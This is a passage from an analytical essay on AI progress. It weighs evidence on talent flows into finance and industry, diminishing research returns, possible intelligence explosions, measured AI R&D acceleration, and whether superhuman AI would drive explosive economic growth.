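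| 9% of researchers, square-root rule | 5% | 21 years |
| 20%, square-root rule | 11% | 22.4 years |
| 20%, output proportional to numbers | 20% | 25 years |
| 75%, square-root rule | 50% | 40 years |
| 20% at random, including two of the ten | 15% | 23.6 years |
| Only the ten exceptional people | 50% | 40 years |

Finance could cause a delay of twenty years only by taking three-quarters of all the researchers, or nearly all of the exceptional ones. The studies of pay and careers show nothing close to a loss of three-quarters, and the Putnam results suggest that the best mathematicians are less likely than their peers to go into finance. Averages can't rule out bad luck with a handful of people, as the IBM case shows. But the last row of the table assumes that nobody replaces the ten people lost, and in practice somebody else often makes the same discovery a little later. In the model of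 Murphy and colleagues, too, the loss depends on the gap between the best person and the next best, which may be small when many able people work on the same problem.

The delay also depends on how far away AI already was. If the programme needed 200 years, an 11 per cent cut in output would add 24 years. A sceptic can get decades of delay from such a cut only by assuming that human-level AI was already centuries off, and in that case finance isn't the main reason it's far away.

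These figures are based on a field of constant size, but AI has been growing fast. NeurIPS, one of its largest conferences, received about 3,200 submissions in 2017 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Authors now write more papers each, so the number of researchers has grown more slowly. But even if it grew by only 10 per cent a year, a field that was always a fifth smaller than it could have been would reach any given size about 2.3 years late, and faster growth would shorten the delay. AI systems now do some of the research too, so the supply of people matters less.

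### AI companies can now outbid the banks

The first step is no longer true for the most sought-after researchers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Few traders of that age earn anything similar. One offer is weak evidence about ordinary salaries, though, and there is little evidence on less senior people. Noobpreneur's *The Best Math Minds Are Leaving Wall Street* (2026) repeats an unsourced report that OpenAI offered junior quants, the mathematicians who design trading strategies, packages worth $3 million. It also describes dinners that Anthropic held for researchers at high-frequency trading firms, and says that Jane Street and Two Sigma, two large trading firms, changed their own offers in response. The article reads like a promotion, so the $3 million figure deserves little weight.

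Hedge Fund Alpha, a trade publication, also describes people moving from finance to AI. It reports that hedge funds are struggling to keep their best quants, and that AI companies want people with published research and doctorates in computer science, mathematics or physics. Karysca Gill, a recruiter it interviewed, questioned whether this was just another temporary hiring bubble. If it is, some of these people may return to trading when it ends. Neither publication gives a figure for how many have moved.

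Figures on graduates' first jobs don't help much either. AllMind AI's *‘The Bermuda Triangle of Talent’*, a summary of a news story, reports that half of Harvard's graduates now go into finance, consulting or technology, compared with one in twenty in the 1970s. That total stays the same when a student turns down a bank to join an AI company, so it can't show whether AI is losing people to finance or gaining them.

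Money and skills can also flow from finance to AI. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022, and Liang used the fund's money to start DeepSeek in 2023. A study of first jobs would have counted a programmer who joined High-Flyer in 2018 as a loss to research, even though the fund was paying for computers that DeepSeek would later need.

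DeepSeek is only one case. Most hedge funds keep their methods secret and have never released a language model. Liang has also said that his company mostly hires recent graduates and people a few years out of university, so the fund seems to have contributed mainly money and computing power rather than former traders. Even so, it's hard to argue that Chinese AI would have advanced faster if Liang had stayed out of finance.

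### From universities to companies

A better argument about lost talent is that AI companies have hired large numbers of researchers away from universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry also built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010.

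Unlike a physicist who becomes a trader, these people still work on AI, usually with far more computing power than a university could give them. Ilya Sutskever, for example, left Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto for Google in 2013 and later co-founded OpenAI. It would be strange to say that his leaving academia delayed machine intelligence.

Universities can still suffer when AI professors leave for industry. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied such departures from American universities between 2004 and 2018 and found that students at those universities afterwards founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The departures of tenured professors and of deep-learning specialists had clear effects, and Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about AI. This is good evidence that losing teachers does harm, though a count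 of start-ups doesn't measure how fast research advances.

In a 2021 study, Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who worked on deep learning, and those whose papers had more influence, were more likely to move to industry. After they moved, other researchers cited their work more at first, but the gain faded over time. Companies may have let them publish less. If so, fewer citations wouldn't mean less progress inside the company, because employers still benefited from discoveries that others couldn't cite or build on. Secrecy could still slow the whole field, because several companies may each have to discover the same thing.

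Some critics of the move to industry have a different concern. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, for example, is largely about how institutions should organise AI research so that it serves the public and gives junior scientists with few resources a chance. AI research could do badly on both counts and still produce human-level machines quickly.

The loss of researchers from universities could delay human-level AI if it needs a new idea that companies have no reason to pursue. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks at universities when most AI researchers had little interest in them, and no company hoping for a product within two years would have paid for all of that work. In the small October 2026 poll of AI researchers, about half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, hiring away the people who might find it, or the professors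 who would have taught them, could cause a delay that nobody notices for years. If bigger and better-trained versions of present systems are enough, the same hiring has probably brought human-level AI closer.

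## Do diminishing returns to research rule out an intelligence explosion?

Progress in a field can slow down even when it has plenty of researchers, because its problems get harder. The philosopher David Thorstad rests much of his case against an intelligence explosion on this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve themselves faster and faster until they were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

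### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad starts by arguing that claims of an intelligence explosion need extraordinary evidence because they involve extraordinary growth rates. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A machine that doubled its intelligence every two years would take twenty years to achieve the same thousandfold gain. Very fast growth also tends to stop. In a famous model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion around 2100.

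He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, as fish in a pond do once the easy ones in the shallows have been caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s the same amount, adjusted for inflation, produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

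In the best-known example, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects the same pattern in AI, whoever does the research, because running out of easy discoveries "is a feature of problems, not agents". He accepts that machines would cope better than people with the growing body of knowledge each new researcher has to master.

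He also argues that a single step that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the whole process of self-improvement, and that physics and money limit it too. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad points out that performance grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. The view that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware implies that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

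This last argument depends on the scale. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a rating climbs steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad asked his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially and said that nobody had. The time horizon now grows exponentially, although Walsh's point about scales applies to it too.

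Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair for Bostrom's curve. It has less force against someone who expects AI to fit ten years of research into two, which would be enough to worry about. But Thorstad is justified in saying that defenders of the faster curves had offered little evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was slightly more intelligent than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns don't diminish later.

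Thorstad also claims that even mildly diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many cycles. This is true if the amount of research stays the same, but in recursive self-improvement, better AI leads to more and better research, which also compounds. Many people who model intelligence explosions already assume that ideas get harder to find. They disagree with Thorstad about whether the gains in research outweigh that difficulty.

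### When does growth accelerate?

Economists compare the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the research effort. Then

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth halves each time A doubles. With a fixed team, percentage growth falls for any β above zero, as Thorstad expects.

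Now suppose that AI does the research, and let A measure how much work a given set of chips can do. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A only if λ/β exceeds 1. When research effort grows steadily, this ratio is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of effort improves technology by more than enough to double effort again.

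The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | 4.7 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 5.3 years, and A becomes infinite. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, so in practice a ratio above 1 would need a low β, for instance λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4. The first row is what a sceptic expects, and it still brings large gains. Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times better in thirty years, even though each doubling is slower than the one before.

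Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of transistor count for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. Chip progress didn't become explosive because denser chips don't increase the number of chip designers. The eighteenfold rise in effort therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad would need evidence that the ratio for AI research is below 1.

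People who expect an intelligence explosion often stress how many AI researchers there could be. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a reply to sceptics, puts the growth of AI's intellectual labour at hundreds of times the growth of people's. How much this helps depends on λ, where the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. A million times as many researchers would speed up progress about 16,000 times if λ is 0.7, but only about 16 times if λ is 0.2.

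Ramez Naam thinks the gain from running extra copies of an AI is small. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel. More agents finish a set of separate problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems improves less and less as their number grows, and it may stop improving altogether. Naam grants that there are few such experiments. The experiments also test copies of today's models, and a better model might organise its copies better.

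### Why the curve stops short of infinity

No real process will follow the last row of the table to the end, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models thinks one will. The equation might describe a few years of progress well and then fail, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

One kind of ceiling limits how good the technology can get. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible program. Training data may lack knowledge nobody has written down. Some things, such as the weather a year from now, are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict. Any of these ceilings could stop an explosion well short of a godlike mind.

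Ord puts more weight on a limit that earlier models left out. He calls it the generation time, meaning the time from one AI system to the improved system that does the next round of research. For progress to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before that date, so the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the year's total progress is finite even if each round brings a bigger improvement than the last.

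The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed doubles after two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to build the new machines. After four years the computers are 32 times faster than at the start. From then on they get 16 times faster every year, which is very fast growth, but the growth rate no longer rises.

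Some improvement loops in AI research are much shorter than others. A system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord thinks the short loops would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. He considers it plausible that growth would rise from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while, and then level off. Such a limited intelligence explosion could still take AI far past human ability.

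### When part of the research stays slow

Thorstad's point about slow steps follows from simple arithmetic. If 90 per cent of the work in a research project runs ten times faster and the rest doesn't change, a 100-day project would take 19 days, with 10 for the slow part and 9 for the fast part. That is 5.3 times faster. Even if the fast part took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never run more than ten times faster.

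The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If that applies to 90 per cent of AI research, research as a whole speeds up about 8.5 times. But the share of work that AI can't speed up can shrink. Once AI does 99 per cent of the work, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred, so it matters a great deal which tasks AI can't yet do.

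Brilliant people have sometimes been a small part of a big project. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. If the project's time had been divided in the same proportions, doing the physics instantly would have brought the bomb forward by only a few weeks. AI research needs much less heavy industry from day to day, but it does need computing power to run experiments.

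The dispute is therefore about whether more thinking can replace computing power. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more of it per unit of computing power, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however plentiful the other becomes.

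The table shows what happens if AI increases the amount of thinking a thousandfold while computing power for experiments stays the same. It assumes the two inputs count equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output, compared with before | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

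A better researcher wastes fewer experiments, because she spots bugs before the run starts and learns from a small model what others learn from a large one. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and reasoning alone can't reveal which. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that machines have mastered, since people can check the answers and let the machines practise thousands of times. Checking takes far more computation in AI research, though, because testing a new training method means training a model, while a computer can check a proof without training anything.

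Measurements of the elasticity haven't settled the question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from the records of leading AI companies. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. The result depends on whether one assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

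### Efficiency and capability

The growth equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students could have done the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks.

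His model keeps the number of chips and human researchers fixed, and an explosion then requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do limit overall progress. If it only becomes more capable, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and it has no more automated researchers than before. Each kind of progress has its own ratio like λ/β, and both ratios must exceed 1.

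Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency gains and finds that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. These rates give a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimates he collects for other periods and other parts of AI vary as widely.

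| What researchers measured | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

For capability, he starts from the time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He then uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much more work can be automated as the horizon grows, and finds that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

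This estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, which makes slow tasks much less of an obstacle than in the simple speed-up calculation. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, unlimited efficiency could raise research output at most about 370-fold, compared with tenfold if the elasticity were zero. Tadepalli's range for the elasticity includes zero.

He drew values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws, so the most useful thing to measure is how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

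The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This omission probably makes an explosion look easier than it is. Companies' computing power grew quickly in the same years as their staff, so some of the progress he credits to researchers may have come from extra experiments. On the other hand, the model always leaves some tasks to people and makes no special allowance for an AI that chooses research directions better than any human can.

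### What the companies measured about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI does, and Naam thinks these figures count against a sudden takeoff. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models completed, without human help, 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached the same success rate on three-hour coding tasks.

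The two figures come from different models and kinds of task, and Naam admits that the comparison isn't like for like. Benchmark tasks need a clear right answer so that a computer can mark them, while real research tasks often depend on things that nobody wrote down. But AI would have to do the real tasks to improve itself, so OpenAI's number is the better guide for this purpose. In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied.

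Anthropic's figure instead measures the share of the company's research and development that AI "led". The company sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. In August 2026, AI led 26 per cent of the work, still under human supervision. By Naam's account, the company reported no cases in which AI completed research tasks autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI leads.

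Naam concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He is much more sceptical than Tadepalli, whose central estimate puts the loop almost exactly at that threshold. Both estimates depend on the rate of efficiency progress or something close to it, and Tadepalli's sources for that rate disagree by a factor of ten. Naam says he could be wrong, as earlier forecasters were when they underestimated AI.

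According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more research spending than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, which most people who model explosions already assume. An explosion would be impossible only if β were at least as large as λ.

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors (2026) also distinguish capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, they want to measure directly how research output responds when AI improves, without assuming how the different tasks fit together. This is a sound way to avoid the weakest parts of Tadepalli's own model, but it relies less on historical data, so companies would have to supply new data.

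### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it says the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

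The estimate comes from an index Anthropic built from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) attributes to METR two possible explanations for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

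METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Todd had raised that possibility earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggesting that Mythos might be strong because of an unusually large increase in training. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would have added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

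METR acknowledges that the 80 per cent is a guess. Other things can speed up progress too, and METR thinks they probably did in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates an earlier acceleration to when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The acceleration appeared on three of Epoch's four measures but not on the fourth, an index of coding problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

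Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Those who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Even if the staff were right, the two figures could be consistent. If half of the work that determines the pace ran 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would run about 1.8 times faster.

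METR's result counts against sceptics who thought that AI was not yet speeding up AI research much. One of Naam's arguments in September was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. That was a reasonable reading of the released models, but the acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8 per cent. METR's central estimate is still well below threefold.

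But METR didn't test whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, which is the condition for an explosion. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, though no faster than before. A year of rising growth rates can't settle the matter either. Ord points out that if a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be accelerating but needn't be heading for infinity on any date. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI to a picker who can reach apples up to a certain height. If they are right, a better model could bring a burst of discoveries, followed by a slower period until a still better model can reach higher.

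The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats from METR, along with the opposing one that the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

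Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the eleven weeks.

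## Could AI become superhuman without transforming economic growth?

AI could outperform every human scientist while the economy kept growing at close to its usual pace. Economists who expect this argue that nearly everything people buy depends on complementary activities, which can't easily replace one another, so the slowest ones limit total output. A new hospital, for example, needs drawings, concrete, electricians and nurses. Even if AI produces perfect drawings in ten seconds, the hospital can't open until the electricians finish.

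Suppose AI makes activities that account for 20 per cent of an economy's costs, such as accounting and programming, free. Suppose also that all the people and equipment they used move to the other activities, and that the economy still needs everything in the same proportions. The other activities then get 100 per cent of the resources instead of 80 per cent, so output rises by 25 per cent (100/80 = 1.25). Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling the recent American rate. But the gain comes only once, and further improvements in accounting or programming would add nothing to output.

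The real gain would come more slowly, because accountants can't become electricians overnight. It could also be larger, because people can often replace something slow with something cheap, as when a patient takes advice from a program instead of visiting a doctor. If activities with a share s of costs become free and the elasticity of substitution σ, which is zero for fixed proportions, is below 1, output is multiplied by

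(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output, fixed proportions | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | No limit |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | No limit |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | No limit |

The last column overstates the effect because no activity becomes entirely free. If the same 20 per cent of activities became ten times cheaper, output would rise by 58 per cent with an elasticity of 1. The share of activities automated (the rows) matters as much as the elasticity (the columns). As in research, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the limit tenfold even with fixed proportions. A sceptic therefore has to argue both that the slow activities are hard to replace and that AI won't learn to do them.

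### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol described how activities become relatively more expensive when their productivity lags behind the rest of the economy. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play Beethoven as it did in Beethoven's lifetime. But the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries that are becoming more productive, or they will take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. The Baumol effect is the tendency of spending to shift towards such activities, which slows overall growth.

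Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, illustrate this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Making the writing 100 times faster might only double the economy's size. This happens if writing and construction each start with half the costs and the two goods are always produced in the same proportions, since 1/(0.5 + 0.005) is 1.98. Construction then makes up 99 per cent of costs, so another hundredfold improvement in writing would add only 1 per cent to output. If writing instead became 10 per cent more productive every year, the economy would grow by 4.8 per cent in the first year but only 1.2 per cent in the twenty-first.

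The same thing has happened in real economies. Televisions and food became cheap, but they are poor substitutes for health care and education, which now take a larger share of people's income. Ramani and Wang also cite a study by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, which found that uneven innovation across American industries has slowed overall productivity growth. They point out that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They accept that growth could accelerate, but think nobody should expect it to without strong evidence.

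Baumol's argument doesn't show which activities will stay slow, though. A quartet can now record Beethoven once and reach millions of listeners with no extra work.

### What happens when machines do everything?

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. In their model, the economy needs many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Automating another task helps growth, because a country can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. But the automated tasks also get cheaper, and their share of spending shrinks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the two effects can balance, and growth stays steady. This may be why growth hasn't accelerated as machines took over most farm work and much factory work.

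The result changes once machines can do every task. Output then depends only on technology and the number of machines, and machines can produce more machines. With fixed technology the economy grows at a constant rate, but if technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises. If machines also do all the research, output in some versions of the model becomes infinite by a certain date, though no real economy could follow the model that far. One essential task that only people can do is enough to prevent this. In a passage that Ramani and Wang quote, the three economists warn that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

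Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated the effect of such weak links in 2026, using data on several decades of automation. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), growth in their simulations passes 20 per cent a year and rises towards infinity under some assumptions, but continues as usual under others. A critic, Coey (2026), cites two of their more cautious figures in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In that simulation, the weak links delay an explosion by decades but don't prevent it.

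The length of the delay depends on how fast machines take over the slow tasks, and past automation may be a poor guide to that. A loom could only weave, so automating other kinds of work required separate inventions. A general AI might move from one slow task to the next much faster. But the easiest tasks may have been automated first, and those that remain may require physical work, trust or a licence.

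The economist Luis Garicano accepts the weak-links argument but still expects a great deal from AI. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he says AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one. But he thinks clinical trials and other slow steps will keep growth below the rates that many people in Silicon Valley predict.

### The case for explosive growth

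People who expect explosive growth usually mean about 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the current world rate. An economy growing at 30 per cent doubles in 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. As Discover explains, the main one is that businesses can reinvest their profits in more power stations, factories and computers, but not in more people, whose numbers depend on births and immigration. An AI that could do any job would remove that limit. Suppose an AI worker, with its chips, electricity supply and robot body, costs $100,000 to build and produces $50,000 a year after upkeep. If the owners spend 60 per cent of this on building more AI workers, their number grows by 30 per cent a year without any further inventions.

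Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output even without new ideas. The extra workers also have ideas that everyone can use, so output more than doubles. For most of history this helped growth accelerate, because more food meant more people and more people meant more ideas. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, since their owners would build more of them as long as it was profitable.

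Erdil and Besiroglu then examined nine objections, including production bottlenecks, regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they left open how much superhuman ability is worth economically and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

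The prediction of rapid growth depends mostly on that condition. In the example above, if the AI worker needs a human supervisor for a tenth of every job, the number of supervisors limits how many AI workers are useful, and the 30 per cent growth stops when the supervisors run out. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a model called GATE, in which growth surged more easily than they had expected. GATE shows what would follow if AI could take over enough tasks, but it can't establish that AI will be able to.

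The economist Matt Clancy debated Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* He granted that growth has accelerated before and that some Asian economies grew at double-digit rates for a time, but objected that people don't usually credit these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. The Asian economies were also catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, which a country at the frontier can't do. Still, they showed that factories, roads and skills can multiply quickly when investment is high, and the argument for explosive growth depends partly on that.

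Anthropic has published economic scenarios with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year. In the fastest, the economy would double in under five years and 12 per cent of workers would be unemployed. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), compares this pace with the quarter-century in which China went from poor farming country to advanced economy. She complains that such studies focus almost entirely on how much AI could help people produce, and that few address what the extra productivity would be for. Growth depends on meeting people's needs and wants, so it matters what they would want to buy.

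### How much more computing will people buy?

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, made an argument about demand in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He accepted that computing might become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years and described two possible results. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost. They would then stop contributing to growth, and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. Or they might take over more and more human activities, as they had taken over photography and music, and those activities would then improve as fast as computers.

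He thought the second result could be dramatic. He wrote that technical progress in telecommunications jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990 for anything that could be sent digitally. A few years of such growth across the economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's singularity.

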